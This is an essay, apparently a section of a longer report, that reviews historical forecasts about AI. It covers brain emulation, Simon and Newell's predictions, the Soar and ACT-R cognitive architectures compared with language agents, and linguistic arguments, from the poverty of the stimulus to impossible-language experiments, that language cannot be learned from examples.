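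*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation may match a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

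Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed of connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does. The lack of data is a more basic limit. Researchers can record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but no method has captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They rarely have both a wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same animal. Even when they do, the diagram usually lacks the chemical information that would show how strongly one cell affects another.

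Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. The first complete connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post, estimates that scanning alone would take about 80 years of electron microscope time for a mouse brain and 190,000 for a human one, at a cost on the order of $100 billion.

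The worm C. elegans shows that a wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a nervous system. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. Newer models reproduce specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but the necessary level of biological detail is still unknown. A lack of computing power can't explain the difficulty, because any modern computer can simulate 302 fairly detailed neurons.

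Neuroscientists seem to expect slow progress. In a 2025 survey of 312 of them by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median date for a successful emulation was about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These forecasts can't be checked yet, and respondents have little to guide them on the exact date of something they expect to take a century. The 20-year forecast for the worm is more informative, because it suggests that respondents think the main difficulty is understanding neurons rather than simulating large numbers of them.

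### Who was overconfident

Markram was overconfident even though he was a leading authority on the cells he wanted to simulate. Most of those who doubted him were also neuroscientists. He was the project's founder and chief advocate, at a time when the Commission was looking for ambitious projects to fund. His critics had a stake too, since many feared that the project would take money from other research. But they identified specific data that a simulation needed and nobody had, so their objections were better evidence than their motives.

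The critics were also forecasting within their own field. They could judge from their knowledge of neuroscience whether researchers would soon know enough about the brain to reproduce one. A neuroscientist who says that the necessary measurements don't exist would need a further assumption to conclude that human-level AI is equally far away, namely that a machine can reach it only by copying a brain.

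Markram's failure to keep the ten-year promise does not support that extra premise. If he had succeeded, and the simulation had also thought and behaved like a human brain, he would have shown that a computer can do what a human brain does. His failure showed only that nobody could build such a simulation by 2019 with the available data and methods. During the same decade, other researchers trained increasingly capable neural networks without a map of a brain. These networks used point-like units and the general kind of learning algorithm that Markram had suggested was only a way to acquire more if–then rules.

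## Unified theories of cognition as a route to general intelligence

Markram wanted to reproduce the brain's tissue, but Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, thought this was unnecessary. They studied the steps people take to solve problems and wrote programs that took similar steps. Simon presented their forecasts to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, in a speech the two published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

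Operations researchers could already solve problems they could state in numbers and knew a method for solving. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon points out that most executive decisions are not like this. Somebody drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. People manage such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that used heuristics to prove theorems, and they also used it to predict how people would behave on the same problems. Simon admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". The bridging assumption was that what worked in those few cases would carry over to everything else people think about.

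Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. The first was that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 30 years late, and *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) notes that even this was not an official title match. The second was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The closest match Sullivan found was a program at Argonne National Laboratory that in 1996 settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s. A person had posed the question, so the program supplied only the proof.

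The other two predictions are harder to score. Simon predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, but he did not say which critics or how many. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Most psychologists were not writing programs by 1967, but the part about qualitative statements is so loose that readers can disagree about whether the prediction came true. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians.

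In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Computers did eventually beat the world chess champion and prove a theorem that had puzzled mathematicians for decades, but his reasons held up less well. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does, and it could do nothing except play chess. Early researchers had believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser (2016).

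Simon's best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. The forecast had not come true by either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving, and dealing with customers face to face. But comparative advantage is about relative cost, and a machine can be capable of a job that a person still does more cheaply. Simon expected many people to keep their jobs even though machines would be technically able to do them.

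### One architecture behind all thinking

Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program and the program that proved theorems could not do each other's tasks. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how Newell then concentrated on this inflexibility, which kept such programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) follows this work through to production systems, which are collections of if–then rules. In an example that Newell and Simon used, a thermostat has a rule to turn on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

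In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued that psychologists should stop writing a separate theory for every task. A person uses the same memory and decision-making machinery to memorise lists, type letters and solve puzzles. A theory of that shared machinery would have to fit the results of experiments on all these tasks at once, leaving much less freedom to adjust it to each one. Newell called for a cognitive architecture, a set of memories and processes that stays the same whatever the task. His candidate was Soar, which he had developed in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

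Laird (2022) hypothesizes in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that regularities above the level of neurons are enough to capture what the mind does. If so, programmers can build the architecture as an AI system in ordinary code, without simulating neurons. Soar represents most of its knowledge as symbols, though whether neural networks need anything similar is disputed. Laird's working assumption is that abilities such as creativity and analogy require more knowledge rather than more mechanisms. This implies that once researchers find the right fixed architecture, they can add knowledge until the system is generally intelligent, but it gives no date.

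### How Soar makes a decision

The water-jug puzzle, a standard exercise for people learning Soar, shows how the system works. The aim is to get exactly one litre into the smaller of two unmarked jugs, which hold five litres and three litres when full. Suppose each jug currently contains three litres.

Soar keeps the current situation and the goal in working memory. All the rules whose conditions match the situation fire at the same time, and some of them propose operators, which are possible actions. Here the rules propose filling the large jug, emptying the large jug, emptying the small jug, and pouring from the small jug into the large one. Other rules can create preferences among operators, and a fixed procedure then chooses between them. If it selects a single operator, further rules carry it out, working memory changes, and the cycle begins again. Laird puts the cycle at about 50 milliseconds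 or less, which is fast enough to react in real time.

No rule determines which of the four operators is best. Soar has reached an impasse, meaning it lacks the knowledge to choose, so it creates a substate, a separate workspace for breaking the tie. According to Soar's official tutorial, *Planning and Learning*, Soar copies the jugs into the substate and tries the operators on the copies. Pouring from the small jug into the large one adds the two litres needed to fill it and leaves one litre behind, which is the goal. Soar marks this operator as best, deletes the substate and applies the operator to the original jugs. Further from the goal, a trial may produce no clear answer, so Soar has to look ahead another step. This can lead to another impasse inside the substate and eventually a stack of substates.

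Soar then learns from the result through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate, finds the facts about the original situation that the answer depended on, and turns them into the conditions of a new rule. In the puzzle, the new rule would roughly be to prefer pouring from the small jug into the large one when both hold three litres and the aim is one litre in the small jug. The next time Soar is in this position, the rule fires and there is no impasse. Chunking replaces slow deliberation with a quick response, although Laird found that Soar's levels of processing do not fully match the popular distinction between fast and slow thinking.

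What Soar learns depends heavily on the rules a programmer has already written. Another exercise in the tutorial is the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. With two of each on the right bank, sending one missionary across alone left the other outnumbered, so Soar learned to reject any crossing with one missionary. That also ruled out a missionary crossing with a cannibal, which is safe and which the solution requires. The learned rule didn't distinguish the two moves because the programmer's rule for moving people never checked who else was in the boat. The tutorial has the programmer rewrite that rule. Laird reports that a newer version of chunking guarantees correct rules, but only relative to the reasoning that produced them.

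### ACT-R and the fit to human data

ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, is about as old as Soar and has a similar overall structure. Its users are mainly interested in modelling people and relating the parts of the model to brain regions, while Soar's users mostly build AI agents. In Soar, many rules fire together and contribute to the choice of an operator, whereas in ACT-R only one matching rule fires at a time. This is usually the rule with the highest utility, a number that ACT-R adjusts according to how well the rule has worked before.

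ACT-R also predicts how long it takes to remember something. Each fact has an activation, B, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the uses, and retrieval time is proportional to e^(−B). If a person used a fact once, 100 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If they also used it four seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.1 + 0.5), or about −0.5, and retrieval is six times as fast. Facts also gain activation from related ideas. For someone canoeing, the word "bank" is more likely to bring to mind the side of a river than a place to keep money.

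Soar's designers later adopted both mechanisms, and a Soar model that uses them produced one of the closest fits to human data. In the Remote Associates Test, people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Jule Schatz and colleagues gave Soar a large store of word associations and let activation spread from the three words. Laird reports that the best version of the model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how difficult people found the problems (R² = 0.98).

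This is good evidence about human memory, but it doesn't show whether a machine needs a memory like that. Forgetting what it hasn't used lately may be a sensible way for a brain to save resources, but a computer can search a large store of text without forgetting any of it. A program that solved the hard word puzzles as easily as the simple ones would do better on the test, even though it would fit the human data less well.

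### What the architectures achieved

The largest Soar program is still TacAir-Soar, from the 1990s, which has more than 8,000 rules. In military training simulations, it flew all the tactical missions of American fixed-wing aircraft, changed its plans in flight and communicated in standard military language. A more recent agent, Rosie, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in English, often after a single teaching session. Other Soar agents have controlled over 20 kinds of robot, and some have run for 30 days without interruption. Other architectures have been used in applications such as tutoring software.

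Laird compared Soar with a list of fifteen capabilities, nine of them from Newell's 1990 book. He gave it a "yes" for eight, "partial" for five and "no" for two, which were a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He cautioned that researchers tend to count a capability as present once a few agents have shown it on particular tasks, and that many of the yeses would be only partial by a stricter standard. After 40 years of work on Soar, he felt that essential elements were still missing. Above all, an agent could not become generally capable by itself, starting from the architecture and some innate knowledge. Even Rosie could not get far without human guidance, and it could not understand unrestricted English.

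Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, give two reasons why such systems lost ground in AI. They only worked in domains that somebody could describe in logical terms, and they needed many rules written in advance. Adding knowledge took experts a great deal of time, though it had seemed like the easy part, to be done once the machinery was in place. The work also had no obvious end, because a fighter pilot's 8,000 rules are of little use to an agent that has to clean a kitchen.

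### One mechanism in the cortex

The engineer Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm, also looked for one mechanism behind all thinking, but in the cortex. His 2004 book *On Intelligence* took up a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that every part of the cortex runs the same basic procedure, whether it deals with sight, touch or language. Hawkins argued that this procedure stores patterns and predicts what comes next. In 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to build software on this principle.

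In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he added that each small column of the cortex learns its own models of objects and stores them in reference frames, which record where things are relative to each other. He expected that a truly intelligent machine would have to do the same, and also learn continuously and through movement. He did not think the deep learning systems of the day were intelligent, or that they would become so without these features.

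Hawkins was right that a system can learn a great deal by predicting, since that is how language models begin their training. But he expected the results to come from a design based on the cortex, and they came instead from networks that learned mostly from text, had no body, and usually kept fixed parameters after training. His claim was a poor guide to which systems would improve fastest over the next five years. Its account of the final goal is still open, because someone who thinks these models fall short of general intelligence can argue that they need what Hawkins described.

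### The parts list and the language agent

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, published what they called a standard model of the mind. They based it on what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, had in common after decades of largely separate development. A few years later, programmers began building language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model, carry out the actions it chooses and feed back the results. The table compares the standard model with such an agent, following the scheme of Sumers and colleagues.

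| Part of the standard model | In Soar | In a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Goals, perceptions and intermediate results | The text the model receives at each step, and variables the program carries forward |
| Declarative memory | Stored facts and past episodes | Searchable notes, documents and records of earlier steps |
| Procedural memory | If–then rules | The model's parameters, the program's code and saved skills |
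| Action selection | A fixed procedure chooses one operator per cycle | The model proposes actions and the program carries one out |
| Perception and movement | Sensors and motors | Tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code |

The likeness suggests a possible defence of the whole tradition, that Newell and his successors may have had the right parts and lacked only the knowledge that language models have now supplied. In 2022, Laird could not tell whether Soar lacked common sense because nobody had given it the knowledge or because its memories and learning mechanisms could not have handled it.

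Researchers have since tried to fill the gap directly. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommender, Soar queries a language model whenever it reaches an impasse and stores the answer as a new rule through chunking. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had language models write Soar rules from plain-language descriptions, run them, and revise them to fix what went wrong. More than 86 percent of attempts produced working rules for water-jug problems. The revised rules took on average about twice the minimum number of decision cycles, roughly a thousandth of what the baseline methods took. In early experiments, smaller models using this method did better than larger ones.

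These results show that a language model can do much of the hand-coding. They are weak evidence that Soar plus a language model would be generally intelligent, because the water-jug problem is a textbook exercise and the system could look up official Soar examples of it. Agents that use no Soar rules have learned to complete week-long software tasks. Their knowledge comes from training on text, by a method that was not part of Soar or ACT-R. Even if those theories identified the right components of cognition, they left out this way of acquiring knowledge, which had been the main obstacle to progress.

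### Foreseen or read in afterwards

These parts appeared in cognitive architectures before they appeared in language agents. Soar had a working memory, a store of rules and a decision loop in the 1980s, and the standard model of the mind was published about five years before the first well-known language agents. But the standard model described what a humanlike mind consists of, without forecasting that a network trained on text would become capable once given a memory and a loop.

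Sumers and colleagues describe their scheme as a way to survey existing agents retrospectively, and it is flexible enough to fit almost any of them. Three of their five example agents (SayCan, ReAct and Tree of Thoughts) have no long-term memory in the scheme's sense. Because the scheme fits agents both with and without long-term memory, it does not predict that agents will have it.

They also suggest thinking of a language model as a probabilistic production system, because a production rule can turn a piece of text X into a longer text XY, and a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation Y. This is correct, but it also applies to much simpler programs that add words to a text. Similarly, they compare the decision cycle to the main loop of a computer program. Any program that acts over time needs to keep track of its current situation, look things up and decide what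 to do next, so engineers could easily have arrived at the same parts without reading any psychology.

Engineers often seem to have arrived at the mechanisms of older cognitive architectures independently. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten of these architectures with eight families of software for running agents and 42 more specialised systems. For each mechanism, Fan and Lan asked how fully a modern system implements it and whether the system's builders credited the older architecture. For nine of the ten architectures, they found a modern counterpart that at least runs automatically, and in many cases one that also improves with experience. But they documented a line of descent from only one, the belief–desire–intention design, in which an agent commits itself to a plan and reconsiders it under set conditions. They classified the memory systems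 that most resemble ACT-R as different solutions to a similar problem. These classifications are provisional and come from a single coder, and engineers may have borrowed ideas without saying so.

A better test is whether modern agents have needed the distinctive features of the older designs, such as Soar's way of handling an impasse. Fan and Lan found systems that diagnose errors, systems that try out a fix in a protected copy, and systems that learn from failure. None of those they reviewed combined all the steps as Soar does, where a specific type of impasse leads to a separate substate and then to a new rule with exactly the right conditions. Agents have so far become very capable without this combination, though Fan and Lan think it is worth testing in them and do not assume that it would help.

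The scheme did better when Sumers and colleagues used it to look ahead. In 2023 they pointed out that language agents mostly added to their memories, and that hardly anyone had studied how agents should revise or delete them. They also knew of no agent that learned better ways to search its own memory. By 2026, Fan and Lan could list several systems, including AgeMem and Memory-R1, that learn from results how to manage their memories. Sumers and colleagues didn't say when such systems would appear or how much they would gain, so this was more a research suggestion than a forecast that could be scored. An engineer watching an agent's notes pile up might have suggested the same thing, but the comparison with human memory did point to a real gap before others filled it.

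## Arguments that language or thought cannot be learned from examples

Programmers wrote much of the knowledge in Soar agents by hand, while language models learned theirs from text. Many linguists had doubted that grammar, at least, could be learned from examples alone. Their best-known argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, is that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language unless part of it is inborn. The influential linguist Noam Chomsky developed this argument in the 1960s. The view that much of grammar is inborn is called nativism.

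The standard example is about yes/no questions. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front, as in "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence, or that it is to move the "is" in the main clause. Both rules give the right answer for short sentences, but they differ for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

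Children seem to choose the second rule, which depends on a sentence's structure, not its word order. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children of about four and a half and older applied it consistently. Yet parents don't usually explain the rule, and sentences that would show a child which rule is right are rare. One count found them in fewer than 0.1 percent of the sentences adults say to children. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) found 0.22 percent in its own collection of text.

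In Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, a child has to pick one rule from many, the evidence is consistent with most of them, and children reliably pick the right one anyway. A general-purpose learner would have no obvious way to do this, so children must have inborn biases specific to language. Any learner does need some bias, since any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many rules. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, compare learning without bias to asking how close a runner can get to the finish line without saying where the runner started. But the bias might be a general preference for simple explanations, and the argument has to exclude that possibility to show that the bias is specific to language.

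The argument is about a child, who hears perhaps 10 to 50 million words by the age of five. A developer can give a network thousands of times as much text. To forecast from this argument that the network will fail, one must also assume that more text would not make up for the lack of a built-in grammar, or that no general-purpose learner has a suitable bias.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published a theorem that appeared to supply that premise. In Gold's model, a learner receives grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. Every sentence of the language appears eventually, and nobody tells the learner which sentences are ungrammatical. The learner succeeds on a language if it guesses a correct grammar after finitely many sentences and never changes that guess. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed on every language in the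 class, whatever order the sentences arrive in.

Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. For example, suppose the only word is "a". The possible languages are {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, plus the infinite language that contains every string of a's. A malicious teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses the first language, then adds "aa" until the learner guesses the second, and continues like this forever. A learner that can identify every finite language has to keep changing its guess, so it never settles on the infinite language, even though the teacher presents every string in it.

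The theorem is correct, and it applies to children as much as to machines. Gold suggested three ways children might still learn a language: the class of human languages might be much narrower than assumed, children might receive unrecognised corrections, or the order of the sentences they hear might not be arbitrary. Nativists developed the first idea. Statistical learning uses a version of the third, because real speakers don't choose sentences to mislead the learner, and they produce different sentences with different probabilities.

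Once sentences have probabilities, silence becomes evidence. Suppose a learner suspects that its language allows a construction which, if allowed, would appear in one sentence in a thousand. The chance of hearing 10,000 independent sentences without it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

so the learner can fairly safely conclude that the construction is not allowed. No one has had to correct it. A language model also has an easier task than Gold's learner, since it never needs to settle on exactly the right grammar. It needs only to give good probabilities to the next word.

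In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved that an ideal learner can learn any computable language from grammatical sentences alone, if a suitable random process generates them. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that this learner performs calculations no computer can carry out, and that practical learning from limited data still requires limits on what the learner considers. Their point about speed and data is fair, but it leaves open which limits are necessary and whether they have anything to do with grammar.

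### Too weak, then too powerful

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky also addressed statistical models directly, comparing "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. Presumably no one had ever said either, so he concluded that any statistical model would reject both "on identical grounds", although only the first is grammatical. This is true of a model that gives zero probability to whatever it has not seen, but a model that groups words into classes can distinguish the two, because adjectives come before nouns far more often than after them. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model of this kind on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the other.

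Later papers that Chomsky co-wrote repeated the doubt for newer models, and made claims about machines that are specific enough to test. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Berwick and colleagues doubted in 2011 that recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and carry information forward, could ever be much more powerful than models that count pairs of words. In 2015 Everaert and colleagues claimed that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without certain built-in formal structures.

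Many people outside nativism were also sceptical, and the systems of the time gave forecasters little reason to expect ChatGPT. Chater, who was optimistic about statistical learning, wrote with colleagues in 2006 that neural networks for language "often scale poorly". A leading recurrent network of 2011 produced text such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests", and its developers called it a surprisingly good language model.

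Chomsky's remarks at a 2011 MIT symposium were mostly about what counts as science. He said that statistical work on language had had "some successes, but a lot of failures", and objected to researchers who counted approximating unanalysed data as success. The quotation comes from Peter Norvig's reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Somebody could accept the objection and still expect statistical programs to translate, answer questions or write code.

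In 1957 the objection to statistical models was that they were too weak to learn English, but by 2023 it was almost the opposite, that they could learn too much. In *Noam Chomsky: The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in The New York Times on 8 March, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that differences from human reasoning gave programs like ChatGPT "ineradicable defects". They called the programs "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", because the programs could learn languages that no human could. A fluent chatbot is evidence against the first objection but not the second.

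The article did make some predictions. Chomsky and colleagues allowed that machines might one day surpass human minds in insight and creativity, but did not see that day approaching. Fortune (2023) summarised this as AI equal to human intelligence being "still far away", which is hard to score because it has no date. The article also predicted, more concretely, that the programs may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to anyone, because they cannot explain the rules of English syntax. One correct reading would not refute "may well", but the premise that the programs cannot explain syntax no longer holds. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald gave the latest chatbots an odd question that sceptics had devised about the grammar of an invented verb, "glart". Although they are professional linguists, they weren't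 sure how to answer it themselves. They judged the chatbots' answers linguistically excellent, and one answer included a sensible caveat about how the verb might work.

### Testing networks on grammar

Researchers had begun testing networks systematically a few years earlier. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested recurrent networks on subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where matching the verb to the nearest noun would give "is". A network trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural made errors in fewer than 1 percent of sentences, but the rate rose to about 18 percent when four nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb. A network trained only to predict the next word made errors in about 7 percent of all sentences.

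Linzen and colleagues concluded from a careful experiment that predicting text was not a sufficient training signal for this kind of grammar. This proved wrong in 2018, when Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained better-tuned recurrent networks on text prediction alone. Their networks did not lag far behind Italian speakers at agreement, even in grammatical nonsense sentences where meaning could not help. Linzen and colleagues had mistaken a weakness in one network for a weakness in the training method.

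The transformer GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, also learned by predicting text. Futrell and Mahowald report that it gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after every plural subject and after 79 percent of singular ones. People produce the right form in such sentences 85 percent of the time. These tests compare two verbs in the same context because comparing the probabilities of whole sentences can mislead. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability than the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" because the words in the first are more common.

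A network might still have memorised similar sentences. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on English-like text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The text therefore fit both a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the models gave a higher probability to the verb that agreed with the subject.

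The record on question formation itself is more mixed. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order instead of the correct, structural rule. Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but trained models to predict the text, and these models learned the structural rule. Natural text is harder to learn from. Yang and colleagues asked models to choose between correct and incorrect questions, where guessing would score 50 percent. Small transformers trained on roughly the amount of language that children hear scored about 54 to 56 percent. GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored 79 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on all nine types of sentence in the test, including three types of question.

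The claims of 2011 and 2015 failed because GPT-2, which had no built-in grammar, scored 95 percent on restrictions closely related to the one in Everaert and colleagues' example about the mechanics. The original argument about children holds up better, since none of the successful models learned from as little language as a child hears.

### Impossible languages

The newer claim, that networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, had little evidence behind it when Chomsky made it. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, found that he and like-minded linguists had cited only one experiment. For their own experiments, Kallini and colleagues systematically altered a collection of English text. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. In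 others they reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group they moved the marker for a singular or plural verb four words past the verb, because linguists commonly hold that no human grammar counts words.

Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version of English, five times with different random starting points, and measured perplexity, a model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. Ordinary English was easiest to learn and random shuffles were hardest. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder than ordinary English, and counting rules made even less difference, but in a closer test, models predicted the verb marker best when it came right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2, like people, has a bias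 toward languages in which related words are close together.

The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the study never compared its impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the counting experiment, for example, the natural version put the marker right after the verb, and a learner can find that position without knowing about phrases. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argued that the impossible languages that networks learned poorly were merely more complex or more random. They gave more weight to the finding that networks learned some impossible languages well, which humans supposedly can't.

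Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages and six kinds of alteration. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily than the altered one in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It learned the real language more easily than a version with neighbouring words swapped in eight of the nine languages, but more easily than a version with fully reversed sentences in only two. Ziv and colleagues divided text into units differently and used different training settings, and they acknowledge that this might explain the disagreement with the earlier experiment. They add that a measure of what is natural for a learner should not depend on such choices. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 learned reversed English much less well than ordinary English, but the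 researchers trained only one model per language.

Model size also matters. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, took larger models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on altered English. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on the matching natural one.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (114 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
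|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

The gap nearly closes for reversal and counting. Model size can't fully explain this, because even the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had smaller gaps than the 3-billion-parameter Llama. These models already knew English, so they may have learned to decode altered English, which is easier than learning a strange language from scratch.

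The claim that models cannot distinguish possible from impossible languages is false for random shuffles and roughly right for some milder alterations. Either way, it is very little help in forecasting ability, because a model that can also learn backwards English is no worse at English. The dispute is about whether such a model explains human learning.

### Does success refute the theory?

The psychologist Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argued in 2023 that it does. The models learned grammar from text prediction, with none of the principles that generative linguists, Chomsky's school, had thought necessary. He regards a trained model as a theory of language in its own right and explains this with an example from physics. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square. She can write one equation that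 covers both:

F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

If measurements give α = 0, they favor the second theory. Fitting α is thus a way to compare two theories. According to Piantadosi, training a network compares an enormous number of theories, although the one it selects is very hard to interpret.

Kodner and colleagues reply first with the amount of data. A child hears at most about 10 million words and word-like units a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion:

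300 billion ÷ 10 million per year = 30,000 years

GPT-3 doesn't show that a child could learn grammar without inborn help. Whether models can learn grammar from only as much language as a child receives is a separate experimental question.

One experiment suggests that neural networks are not blank slates. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several designs on a small set of examples that fitted both a structural rule and a word-order rule. Transformers inferred the structural rule, while convolutional networks inferred the word-order rule. The transformer's design evidently contains a bias that helps with language. This weakens Piantadosi's claim that the models succeed with a relatively unconstrained design, but it supports nativism only a little, since the bias did not come from engineers studying grammar.

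Those who argue that language cannot be learned from examples have one remaining objection, that engineering success explains nothing about people, just as aeroplanes don't explain how birds fly. This is a reasonable defence of linguistics, but those who make it concede the main point for forecasting, which is that a machine can have an ability without working the way people do.

Futrell and Mahowald, who also worked with Kallini on the impossible-language study, take a middle position. They think language models do not replace linguistic theory, which still best describes what speakers know, but do show how a general learner can acquire such structure. Rawski and Heinz call this centrism an illusion, and Howitt and Lidz place Futrell and Mahowald among those who think linguistic theory is obsolete.

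Futrell and Mahowald are most useful on the question of forecasts where they explain why older reasoning about learning went wrong. Statisticians had long taught that a learner must consider only a limited range of hypotheses, or it will memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Universal grammar, the nativists' name for the inborn part of language, was a limit of this kind. Experiments in the late 2010s showed that very large networks, with ample capacity to memorise all their examples, often generalise better than smaller ones. They can represent very complicated rules, but training tends to lead them to simple ones. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a soft preference for simple rules can replace the hard limit that people had thought necessary. The experimental results also surprised machine learning researchers, so the mistake was not peculiar to linguists.

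### A proof about human-like cognition

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They offered a proof that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning the required computation grows too fast for any realistic computer as the problem gets larger.

They imagine an engineer who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time to use. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her method has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does only slightly better than guessing:

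probability that A's behaviour suits s ≥ (suitable behaviours ÷ all behaviours) + ε

If 10 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly.

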